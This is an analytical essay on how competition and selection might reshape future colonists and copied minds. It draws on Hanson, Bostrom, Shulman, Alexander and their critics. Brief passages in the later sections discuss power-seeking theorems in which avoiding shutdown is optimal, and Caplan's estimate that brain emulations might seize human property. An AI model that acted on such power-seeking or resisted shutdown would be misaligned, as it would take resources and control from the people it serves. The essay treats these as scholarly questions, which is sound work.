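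These results depend on colonists not coordinating. Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps every colonist close to one standard personality for a million years. If that personality wanted slow colonisation, colonisation would be slow. He thinks the crucial time for such control is when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun any colony that breaks away. As its growth slows, such reprisals get harder. Once enough varied colonists are moving away fast enough, the centre can no longer influence the front with threats or rewards.

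Together with the result about departure times, this is a problem for anyone who hopes to control colonisation, because the slowdown that makes it worthwhile for competitive colonists to leave also weakens the centre's ability to stop them.

Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He did not claim that this future was likely, and said he was neither recommending it nor warning against it. Others took it as a warning. *Against the Empire* (2008) calls the scenario "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism" and argues that, since we can see the possibility so early in our development, we have every reason to avoid it. But foresight stops the race only if nearly everyone who could start one acts on it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which models expanding alien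 civilisations, allows that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of falling into sustained rapid expansion, and notes that individual motives are mostly irrelevant to this kind of selection.

### The few-generations objection

Hanson's model depends on many rounds of competition among colonists. If each generation travels 8 light-years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 12,500 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that two or three generations could be enough to settle almost every reachable star.

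Their plan begins with dismantling Mercury over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The collectors power launchers that fire self-replicating probes directly at other galaxies. In one version, each probe weighs 15 tonnes, carries a 30-gram replicator, travels at 80% of the speed of light and uses nuclear fusion to brake on arrival. Launching two probes to each of about 760 million reachable galaxies would use about six hours of the sun's output. A very long flight needs little more energy than a short one, so there is no reason to stop for fuel along the way. On arrival, the replicators build their own collectors and send probes to the surrounding stars almost simultaneously.

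Armstrong and Sandberg explicitly direct this argument against Hanson. If colonists spread by short jumps, there are many generations of colonies, and their culture has plenty of time to evolve towards reckless expansion. It has far less opportunity to do so if every colony is at most two steps from the founding culture. In the earlier example, where expanders starting at 1% of a population need about 25 rounds to reach half, two rounds raise their share only to about 1.4%.

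The objection seems right if such long flights are possible. Hanson's model allows for them, since colonists choose how far their seeds fly, and if seeds could survive immense distances, long hops would be the fastest strategy. The front would then advance in a few huge leaps, and selection would have had no time to shape the colonists making them. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson rules this out by assuming that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage.

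Much of the disagreement is therefore about dust. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, the number of probes that must set out for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of dangerous particles. Reaching the most distant galaxies takes about 31 probes of their fastest design, which travels at 99% of the speed of light. With ten times as many dangerous particles, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion. Slower probes are much less exposed, because only larger grains can destroy them. Still, Armstrong and Sandberg list dust among their most vulnerable assumptions, and concede that a tenfold increase in large particles would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. They also acknowledge that dust inside our galaxy may force probes to use a few staging points.

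Competition might give colonisers a reason to make some stops again. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) acknowledges that the earlier plan was not designed for speed, and that rivals within a civilisation might choose differently. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources travels directly to a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years for the same trip, but if it first seizes resources close to home and uses them for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214. This strategy fails if the group gathers resources for less than 7 years or more than 40. The stronger group could also have used it.

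As in Hanson's model, expansion in this race provides the resources for more expansion, but the race does not need to consume very much. Sandberg finds that the resources required to reach top speed are very small compared with the space a civilisation can then settle, and he sees no support for the view that large-scale settlement must waste a significant share of resources. However, colonists lose the ability to coordinate over large distances, so he thinks major waste is still possible if they leave without good ground rules.

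Another kind of selection can operate even when there are few generations. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models civilisations that appear at different places and expand at different speeds, and finds that the fast ones tend to dominate the universe even if they arise much less often than slow ones. No colony has to evolve. Civilisations that happened to be fast from the start are favoured in a single round of sorting, like Price's chemist pouring from the stronger flasks.

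A single round of selection threatens values much less than repeated selection within a civilisation, which can strip away anything that slows expansion even slightly. A single round spreads whatever else the fast expanders happened to care about, so their probes might carry generous or terrible values across the universe. The few-generations objection therefore weakens Hanson's case for value erosion more than his case for expansion. The objection also applies only to selection in space. Competition at home may already have shaped the first launchers' values, for instance competition among the uploads whose economics Hanson had written about in 1994.

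### Surviving preferences and possible goals

Hanson's forecast doesn't rely on counting possible goals, so Thorstad's objection to such counts does not apply. In Hanson's model, nearly all colonists could begin with no interest in speed. If a few lineages have that interest, pass it on and are free to act on it, they will end up at the front given enough time. His argument depends on facts about inheritance, travel and the number of generations, which researchers could at least investigate.

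Hanson also predicts behaviour that differs from the self-preservation that instrumental convergence leads one to expect. The lineage at the front lasts even though its members are almost entirely expendable. If a colony kept its seeds at home because 999 in 1,000 would perish, it would soon have no descendants at the front. Selection for expansion can therefore produce agents that care very little about their own survival.

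Colonists at the front of the wave convert almost everything they can use quickly into seeds, and pass over resources that a patient owner could use for billions of years. An agent trying to keep its options open would presumably want a star's steady light, which is useful for a wide range of goals, but these colonists would take it only if it supported growth fast enough to keep up with the wave. The model therefore doesn't support arguments that advanced agents will gather every available resource. It predicts that large amounts would go unclaimed unless stay-put colonists or a slower wave came to take them.

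Hanson hoped the 1998 model would apply beyond space, and suggested companies colonising "spaces of possible concepts and designs" as one analogy. The analogy fits some markets better than others. In the model, whoever reaches empty territory first has the advantage, and those who fall behind have only what is left. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson acknowledged that economies of scale have let people far behind recent human frontiers compete effectively with those on them, and that he had assumed there were no such economies among distant oases.

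## Bostrom on evolution removing what we value

Hanson supposed that the winners of his race could still find value and happiness in their lives. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers what would follow if they could not. He circulated a draft in May 2001 and published the essay in 2004, thanking Hanson for comments. The essay is mostly about competition among uploads, and Bostrom is concerned about the loss of consciousness, play and friendship.

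Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, has improved things so far and will therefore continue to. The past record seems to support this view. Life on Earth began without minds and led to creatures with language and reason, and in the past few centuries people have gained longer lives, more wealth and more knowledge.

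Bostrom has two objections. The first is that this success may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before anyone there can wonder about its origins. Anyone who does wonder lives on one of the remaining 0.1% and looks back on a long run of success. We would see such a record whether the odds were good or bad, so it is poor evidence of which they were. The second objection, which takes up most of the essay, is that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the next stage could still go badly. Similarly, in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) preferred the term "technological development" to "progress" because new capabilities may have made life better in the past but won't necessarily do so in future.

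Bostrom recommends agnosticism about whether evolution leads to a bad outcome by default, because he sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve it. In his best-known conclusion, he argues that if the default is bad, only a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level) could avoid it. The two scenarios he describes therefore don't need to be likely, only plausible enough to undermine confidence.

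### Minds that outsource themselves

In the first scenario, some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI then advance until engineers can isolate a single mental ability, such as arithmetic, and connect it to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can rent arithmetic when it does its accounts, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and pay an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose out over time.

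In the terms of the Price equation, Bostrom's scenario combines transmission, as outsourcers gradually change themselves, with selection, as the hobbyists' share of the population shrinks. Uploads can end up without minds even if none of them wants that, because each step is a sensible purchase.

The scenario depends on minds working better when split into separate modules, and Bostrom admits that they may not. A mathematics module might work well only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular executive module, so that the most efficient package is about as complex as a human mind. He sees no reason to be confident of this, because the human design may be best only for minds made of neurons. Other designs may do better once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data directly between them.

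The argument also assumes that what remains is not conscious. Bostrom reasons by analogy with corporations and states, which are highly complex but, most people think, have no experiences beyond those of their members. We value them for what they do for people, and a colony of unconscious modules would be like a corporation with no people in it. Bostrom fears a rich and capable society with nobody there to benefit, though he does not object to minds that run on silicon if they are conscious and their welfare matters. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he called such a society "a Disneyland with no children", a phrase that the blogger Scott Alexander took up in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). In another post, *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagined a similar result without uploads, in which companies run by algorithms borrow from, build for and sell to one another,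 and the economy keeps growing to no purpose.

The essay has no theory of which mental functions consciousness depends on, so it cannot identify which purchase would end an upload's consciousness, if any would. An executive module that understands someone's goals well enough to run their life might itself be conscious. The lack of a theory would be a serious gap if the essay were making a forecast, but it matters less because the essay is arguing against confidence about the outcome.

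### Conscious drudgery

In the second scenario, consciousness survives but loses most of what makes it worth having. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake. Bostrom points out that the inclination to do these things was adaptive in our evolutionary past, and asks what grounds we have for thinking it will stay adaptive. He suggests that the fittest agents of the future may do nothing but repetitive work, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

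*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, includes the suggestion that AI minds could live much as slaves do, and that selection could produce minds that like it. Whether this would be a loss depends on what makes a life good. If only pleasant experience counts, a mind that enjoys repetitive work may be doing well. Bostrom also values the activities themselves, so by his standards a world of such minds would still be badly impoverished.

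### An evolutionary disequilibrium

Both scenarios seem remote today, when people spend much of their time and money on things that do not give them more descendants. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inclinations evolved under earlier conditions and do not maximise fitness under present ones. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

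Bostrom expects that human preferences would eventually adapt to favor having children if technology and society stayed as they are. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or develop an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could produce this shift sooner. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

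A group with high fertility can still shrink if most of its children leave. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. In an article, the movement calculates that if it starts at 2% of the population and averages eight children per family while everyone else averages two, it will make up half the population within three generations. But it concedes in the same article that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. A group that quadruples each generation but loses 80% of its children ends up with 0.8 members for every one it had before.

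Uploads would not have this leak. According to Bostrom, copying one might take minutes or hours, and the copy would start with all the original's skills and knowledge and, presumably, its fondness for making copies. If an upload population doubled every day, a single upload would have more than a billion successors after 30 days, whereas the world economy has been doubling about every 20 years. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom thinks it has done so for the past two centuries because human reproduction is slow and most people have little interest in maximising it. If uploads copied themselves quickly and wanted to make as many copies as possible, and no legal or social limits prevented this, income would fall until they could no longer afford to copy themselves often. Settling space would help only for a while, because even if a civilisation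 spread in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow as a power of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially.

If this is right, modern leisure reflects a temporary surplus and is weak evidence about what harder competition would leave in place.

### Art and play as display

Disequilibrium doesn't fully explain apparently useless behaviour, because our Pleistocene ancestors also spent effort on it. Biologists often explain such behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health. If music and wit work the same way, competition might preserve them, and perhaps even conscious minds, as evidence of some other useful quality.

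Bostrom cannot rule this out but doubts it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. But this reasoning doesn't apply to other kinds of display. A passage he quotes on the subject includes the prestige contests in which nations build vast road systems and land people on the Moon.

Bostrom's point about auditing is stronger. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could confirm its abilities with far less effort than it takes to demonstrate them through a lifetime of poetry. False claims would still be hard to pass off, but honest agents would no longer have to waste anything to prove themselves. The displays that survived would not all be worth having. Bostrom writes that future signals might resemble the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. At potlatch ceremonies,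 Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

### Two ways to lose

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for agents that remain conscious and keep doing things worth doing for their own sake. Fitter rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The rivals might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

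Bostrom gives no growth rates, but a simple example shows how different these outcomes can be. Two groups start with equal wealth. The eudaemonic group spends some of its income on music and holidays, and its wealth grows at 2% a year. The other group reinvests more, and its wealth grows at 3%. After 100 years, the eudaemonic group's wealth has grown about sevenfold, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 27%. After 500 years, its share is about 0.75%, although its wealth has grown about 20,000-fold.

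If the total were fixed, as in the earlier example with room for just 100 agents, a 0.75% share would be only 1.5% of the eudaemonic group's starting wealth. The slower group's share also depends on the gap between the growth rates. With rates of 2.9% and 3%, that group would still hold 38% after 500 years.

Bostrom considers even a falling share for eudaemonic agents a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but their more efficient rivals would reach most of the unclaimed resources first, as in Hanson's colonisation race.

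Whether that judgement is right depends on where the rivals' wealth comes from. Elsewhere in the essay he allows that non-eudaemonic agents could be beneficial if they increased the total resources available, and gives the example of robots that own property but feel nothing. If trade with such robots raised the eudaemonic group's growth rate from 1% to 2%, after 500 years the group would be 20,000 times as rich as at the start, instead of about 145 times. It would be much better off despite owning less than 1% of the total. A falling share is a real loss if the rivals are taking resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used, but it may not be a loss if the rivals created the wealth themselves.

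### Why markets might not help

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a market would be enough to protect eudaemonic lives. The argument for relying on the market is that people who value such lives can spend their own money on them, so perhaps no special protection is needed. Governments likewise see no particular need to tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves now.

Bostrom argues that property rights may fail. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could rob eudaemonic ones in a coup or a series of minor assaults, or could influence governments to pass favourable laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so he expects them to lose more than they gain. He thinks they might still survive open conflict, because the sides would probably be shifting alliances that include both types, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the eventual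 winners.

Values may also change as an upload learns, adds new abilities or combines modules from different minds, even if error-correcting codes make copying almost perfectly reliable. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand lost its eudaemonic values each year and nobody moved the other way, only about 37% of the original group would still have those values after a thousand years, even if both groups grew at the same rate. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a partial defence. Before changing itself, an agent would authorise others it trusted, or a copy of itself, to reverse any change that its earlier self would have rejected. But even perfect preservation would not help if the starting population included some fitness-maximisers. Bostrom assumes it would, because he thinks at least some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

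The third problem is free-riding. Suppose a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. This outcome is worth 10 units to each of them, and a contribution of 1 unit from each would guarantee it. If each contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million, a person who contributes gives up 1 unit for an expected benefit of 0.00001 units. So nobody contributes, even though each person would have gained 9 units if everyone had.

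Free-riding seems the least threatening of the three to agents who are eudaemonic themselves. Someone who makes music because they love it helps keep the eudaemonic type in existence without contributing to any fund. Free-riding is a much greater problem for people who hope others will go on living such lives.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander applied the argument well beyond uploads. His essay uses Moloch, a figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, to represent a system that everybody keeps going even though nobody wants it. In the general pattern he describes, people compete for some X, and an opportunity arises to get more X by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it do well, and the rest must follow or lose out. By the end, everyone's relative position is roughly unchanged, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

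One of his examples is an island of rats that make art. When food runs short, a sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until no rat makes art. He finds the same pattern in sweatshop owners who would like to pay better wages, countries that arm themselves because their neighbours do, and parents who both take jobs to outbid other families for houses near good schools.

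These examples involve two different processes, selection and incentives. On the island, the artistic rats die out and their taste for art goes with them. The parents still want time at home, and might go back to one income if every other family did the same. Changing the incentives can bring back a value they suppressed, because people still hold it, but once selection has removed everyone who held a value, there may be nobody left who wants it back. Many of Alexander's cases, including arms races and the prisoner's dilemma, work through incentives. They show how readily people can end up in situations they dislike, but are weaker evidence that competition would permanently change what people want.

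Alexander also explains why competition has not already eliminated everything people value. Resources are sometimes abundant, as when a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor and the first animals to find it eat well for a while. Physical limits help too, since a slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep will get less work out of them. Markets and elections partly reward satisfying people, so a coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers. Laws and social norms also let people coordinate.

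He expects technology to weaken most of these protections. Copied minds could use up any surplus, machines need no sleep, and a plantation owner with robot pickers has no reason to offer anyone decent conditions. His remaining hope is coordination, ultimately by a superintelligence that shares human values.

In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, Alexander was much more confident than Bostrom. He was "pretty sure" that intense competition among minds able to edit themselves and one another would necessarily remove everything that was not maximally productive, including love and art. But he thought a singleton was more likely than such a world.

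One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This is somewhat persuasive for traps that depend on incentives, where a few people willing to make sacrifices may be enough to start cooperation. It is less persuasive for selection, because the 5% of unselfishness is a trait that competition could remove. Whether it would survive depends on whether generous agents grow more slowly than selfish ones.

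### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

The power-seeking theorems cover what an agent would seek, but not which of its other traits would last. In the fork, a music lover and a paperclip maker may both go right to keep more end states within reach, and the music lover still loves music afterwards because the model fixes the reward function from the start. The model also leaves out consciousness, so an optimal policy is the same whether or not the agent following it experiences anything.

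A eudaemonic agent can therefore be as motivated to gain resources as any other. In Bostrom's scenarios, it is at a disadvantage because it uses some of those resources to live well, and its rivals don't. Predicting value erosion requires knowing how much this slows the agent's growth, which can't be determined by counting reward functions.

Bostrom notes that eudaemonic powers expecting to lose the competition might cut back on eudaemonic activities in advance to avoid falling behind. Much of what they valued could then disappear before any rival had overtaken them.

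## Economies of copied minds

Bostrom took the economics of his uploads from Hanson, who had worked it out a decade earlier. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson supposed that engineers would learn to copy a brain before they understood how it thinks. A programmer who knows the language old software was written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how the software works. Similarly, someone who could model small units such as synapses, and record how they connect in one person's head, could run that person's mind as software. Hanson later called such a mind an "em", short for emulation, and *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that ems might form.

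An em starts with the skills, memories and motives of the person it emulates. Unlike a person, a trained em can be copied, so training one can supply a million workers.

### How wages fall

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while the original kept her spouse, job and possessions. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above that minimum, even a copy that starts with no money can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist.

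Lawyers who accept this reasoning will keep copying themselves as long as the wage stays above their minimum. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls until it is close to the lowest that any of them will accept.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that clients spend $1 billion a year on contract law whatever the price, which pays 10,000 human lawyers $100,000 each. Running an em lawyer costs $5,000 a year, including loan repayments. Three equally skilled lawyers upload. Ann will not make a copy that would earn less than $60,000, Ben's limit is $20,000 and Carla's is $6,000. All three make copies until the wage falls to $60,000, when Ann stops. Ben stops at $20,000, and Carla continues until the wage reaches $6,000. The same $1 billion then pays for about 167,000 lawyers, and at least 70% of them are copies of Carla, even if everyone who was working at $20,000 stays on. There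 are many more lawyers than before, but a human who needs $30,000 a year to live can no longer live on a lawyer's wage.

If Carla had not uploaded, the wage would have stopped at $20,000, or four times the cost of the hardware. The wage depends on the uploaded person willing to work for the least, not on the average one. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be at most about four times the hardware cost by the time 1,000 people had been scanned and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that copying would also raise the hardware cost, continuing until demand for computers had bid their price up to meet the falling wage.

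A more productive worker can displace one who accepts lower pay. Suppose a fourth lawyer, Dan, does twice as much work as Carla on the same hardware and will not accept less than $10,000. Work that costs clients $6,000 from Carla costs $5,000 from Dan, so he replaces her despite earning more. Copying also makes the most talented workers as plentiful as anyone else, which removes most of the extra pay for talent. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted for Econlib, Hanson concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers would no longer be so expensive. He expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, and he calls all the copies of one person a "clan".

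The 1994 essay acknowledges some obstacles to replacing human workers with ems. Ems without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors' jobs, a million copies of one mind might run short of new ideas, and people learn most jobs by working beside those who already do them.

### What depends on free copying

Wages fall to the cost of hardware only if the number of workers can grow quickly, because employers competing for a fixed number of workers bid wages up towards what the work is worth to them. Copying therefore has to be cheap, legal and acceptable to at least a few able ems, and those few must not collude. A clan that alone had some skill could keep its wages up by limiting its numbers, and Hanson expected some clans to centralise decisions about copying for this reason.

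The dominance of a few clans and the disappearance of extra pay for talent also require free copying, but competition among employers can favour some workers over others without it. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), which reproduces a 2006 email exchange, the bioethicist James Hughes observed that employers already prefer people who work long hours, stay loyal and never organise. He expected some employers to use drugs or implants to strengthen these traits. Such preferences already affect who gets hired and how people behave at work, and with copying they would also affect which workers exist.

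Unrestricted copying would also defeat some obvious remedies. Bostrom notes that a scheme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew, if uploads could copy themselves without limit.

### Who gets copied

Hanson wrote that as wages fell, copying would select able people who would accept low pay and who "value life even when life is hard". Lenders would speed this up by seeking candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Most of the early change in values would come from this selection among existing people. The values of a few unusual people would soon dominate, and after that values could change only as fast as ems' own outlooks drifted or adapted.

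Ems that were reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a small share of the population and its wealth. Ems that copied themselves for pleasure would multiply at first and then lose out, because many of their copies would not earn back their cost. Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term return on its spending, including spending on skills and leisure. Ems would give up frills, but they would keep any rest that made them more productive and would not become as poor as possible. He puts their working day at perhaps 12 hours of subjective time.

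Ems would also have to accept short lives for some copies. In *The Age of Em*, a worker often starts the day by making "spurs", copies that work on a task for an hour or so and then end or retire. Hanson thinks spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay for their sleep and leisure, although whatever they learn is lost. An em that saw this as dying would refuse the work, but Hanson expects more ems to see it as similar to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Ems that want children would be at a disadvantage, since copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

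Hanson has weaker grounds for predicting ems' personalities. He expects them to be unusually conscientious, agreeable, religious and likely to be married, because such people are more productive. But a correlation in today's workforce might not hold among copies of a thousand exceptional people. He also expects poverty to push ems back towards the values of farming societies, such as honour, order and hierarchy. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that income and conservatism are barely related, because richer people tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones.

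### Whether em lives would be good

Hanson thinks many of these lives would be worth living. Ems would be poor, earning little more than their upkeep, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or exhaustion. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, and an em that could no longer compete could retire cheaply by running slowly. Poverty would not carry low status, since almost everyone would be poor. He adds that productive people tend to be happier.

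His judgement also rests on an ethical view. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson said that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so a policy that raised ems' pay by preventing vast numbers of them from existing would have a serious drawback. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, and asked whether Hanson was endorsing what philosophers call the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and happier one. Hanson answered that he had never found it repugnant.

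An em's agreement to be copied is weaker evidence of a good life than it might appear, because copying selects people who value life even when it is hard. Nearly all ems would therefore endorse their existence, whether their world was pleasant or grim. Their endorsement may be enough if a good life consists in getting what one wants, but if it is a matter of how life feels, the answer depends on how ems would be treated.

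Caplan asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson argues that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests it is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan answers that employers rarely use it because free workers would quit, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Hanson also argues that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. This seems right if the point of slavery is to avoid paying wages, because a free em would work for little more than the cost of its hardware, and a slave needs the same hardware. But slavery could still be profitable if fear gets more work out of that hardware. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves might torture stolen copies into working for them.

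Bostrom was less optimistic. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers multipolar outcomes, in which no single power is in control and digital minds compete. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the book suggests that these minds might lose traits that stopped being useful, as whales lost their feet, including consciousness in the extreme case.

Hanson thinks the complexity of the brain would prevent this. If engineers understand brains so poorly that they can only tweak them, ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether, though their interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken. When a reader of Caplan's post suggested removing self-awareness and keeping the intellect, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this.

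Hanson and Bostrom are partly discussing different periods. Hanson's em era ends once people can redesign minds or build better ones, which is about when the outsourcing of mental functions that Bostrom feared would begin. Hanson roughly guesses that the era would last a year or two. Ems would experience this as one or two thousand years, because in his account they typically run about 1,000 times faster than humans. Even if Hanson is right about life in the em era, that would not show that the period after it would be good, and in 1994 he said that this later period was particularly hard to predict.

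### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Shulman thought competition would go further than Hanson expected. He predicted "superorganisms", groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In everyday work, a superorganism could save an em's state when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy from it for every short task, and delete each copy when it finished. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output several times over. A superorganism could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

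Suppose an hour of hardware costs $1. An ordinary em completes one task an hour on average, while copies made from a peak state complete two. If superorganisms compete with one another, the price of a task falls towards 50 cents. At that price, the ordinary em earns 50 cents for an hour that costs it $1, so it can't afford to keep running even if nobody attacks it. Shulman argues that in a market this competitive, even a modest advantage in productivity could be enough to displace ordinary ems.

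Self-sacrifice can succeed as a strategy among copied minds because the saved template persists after a copy is deleted, and the copies' earnings pay for more hardware to run it on. A copy deleted after an hour leaves no successors of its own, so selection acts on the group, one of the higher levels that Lewontin described. Group selection often fails because a selfish variant spreads inside the group. The superorganism has an unusual defence against this, since its members start out identical and it deletes them before experience can change their loyalties.

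Shulman thinks the necessary attitudes already exist. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Some people would also give their lives for a cause, and a soldier willing to die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her projects. An em that cares equally about two of its copies has a reason to make them care about each other.

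The same attitudes could also affect relations between countries. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. That prospect would deter individuals who fear death, but a superorganism could replace its losses on captured hardware and would regard them as routine.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that shared values are expensive to maintain. People share values much more closely within a team or a firm than within a nation. A superorganism that kept replacing its workers from one template would also give up specialisation, since the copy that is best on average may be worse at every particular task than an em (a brain emulation) that has adapted to that task. He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits more cheaply.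 An em could agree before it was created that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Such deals would favour ems that accept them calmly, but would require much less of them than devotion to a group.

Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that em organisations would be somewhat larger than ours. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Hanson's *The Age of Em* also describes workers who accept deletion after an hour and clans whose members trust each other more than families do. Shulman's productivity argument needs little more than such workers and clans. His war example and his suggestion that superorganisms could hold together a world order need loyalty on a much larger scale, and Hanson's doubts apply more strongly to them.

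### Starting from human motives

The em forecast starts from the human population, which anyone can observe, so unlike the power-seeking theorems it does not require counting possible goals. Nobody in Hanson's example has to want power. The lawyer thinks a copy of her would enjoy being alive, a lender wants interest, and a client wants a cheap contract. The em population expands because copies earn more than they cost, and because people willing to make copies that work for low wages end up supplying most of the workers.

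The two approaches also differ about shutdown. In the theorems, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, but the em economy, like the front of Hanson's colonisation wave, favours agents that do not insist on surviving. The results are compatible because competition selects ems that don't mind being shut down, so ems are not a random sample of possible agents.

### Objections to the forecast

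Hughes had described the 1994 scenario as a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson protested that he was forecasting, not recommending, and that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is simplest. Hughes argued, more substantially, that laws can change what gets selected. He suggested limiting work to 50 hours a week and requiring uploads to spend at least 30% of their processing time on unpaid personal enrichment.

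Hanson replied to the general idea of regulating wages by imagining an em called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. Hardware for each worker costs $1 a year, but the legal minimum wage is $100. John would pay $1 million a year if he obeyed the law, but only $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers if he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself, who wouldn't complain. Hanson doubted that any regulator could keep wages above about ten times the unregulated level. This is a good argument against very high minimum wages, but a weaker one against Hughes's rule about free time. That rule would raise the cost of an hour's work by only about 43%, which would make cheating much less tempting, though a rival outside the law's reach would still have an advantage.

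Caplan's main objection is that he expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, in which case most of Hanson's detail about em society would be wrong. Hanson instead compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Which of them is right may depend on who controls copying. If employers can copy whomever they like, they have an obvious reason to select for docility. If ems can veto their own copying, selection favours those who want more copies of themselves, and they may not be docile. When another reader suggested that humans would control the ems, Hanson answered that control is not always easy, and noted that shareholders have little control over public companies.

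Caplan also doubts that humans would be safe. Hanson expects them to own a shrinking share of rapidly growing wealth and to live much like retirees. He argues that people rarely rob or kill retirees because both groups depend on the same laws and financial system. Caplan replies that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. If the chance per generation were one in 10,000, the yearly chance would be only about 1%, so the argument depends on a number nobody knows. Still, a peace that seems very stable to ems could be short by human standards. Caplan does not expect a revolt, though, because he thinks ems would be too docile.

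The assumption that brain emulation arrives before human-level AI may be the weakest part of the forecast. A 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor singled out the related premise that human-level intelligence is too complex to understand before emulation arrives. Hanson told Gizmodo that after centuries of automation, employers still paid far more to rent human workers than machines. In his book, other AI is less than halfway to human level when ems appear. He seems to have kept to a slow timetable, since the topics listed for a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, along with a comparison of ems and language models. Since 1994, AI has advanced a long way without anyone scanning a human brain in enough detail to emulate it.

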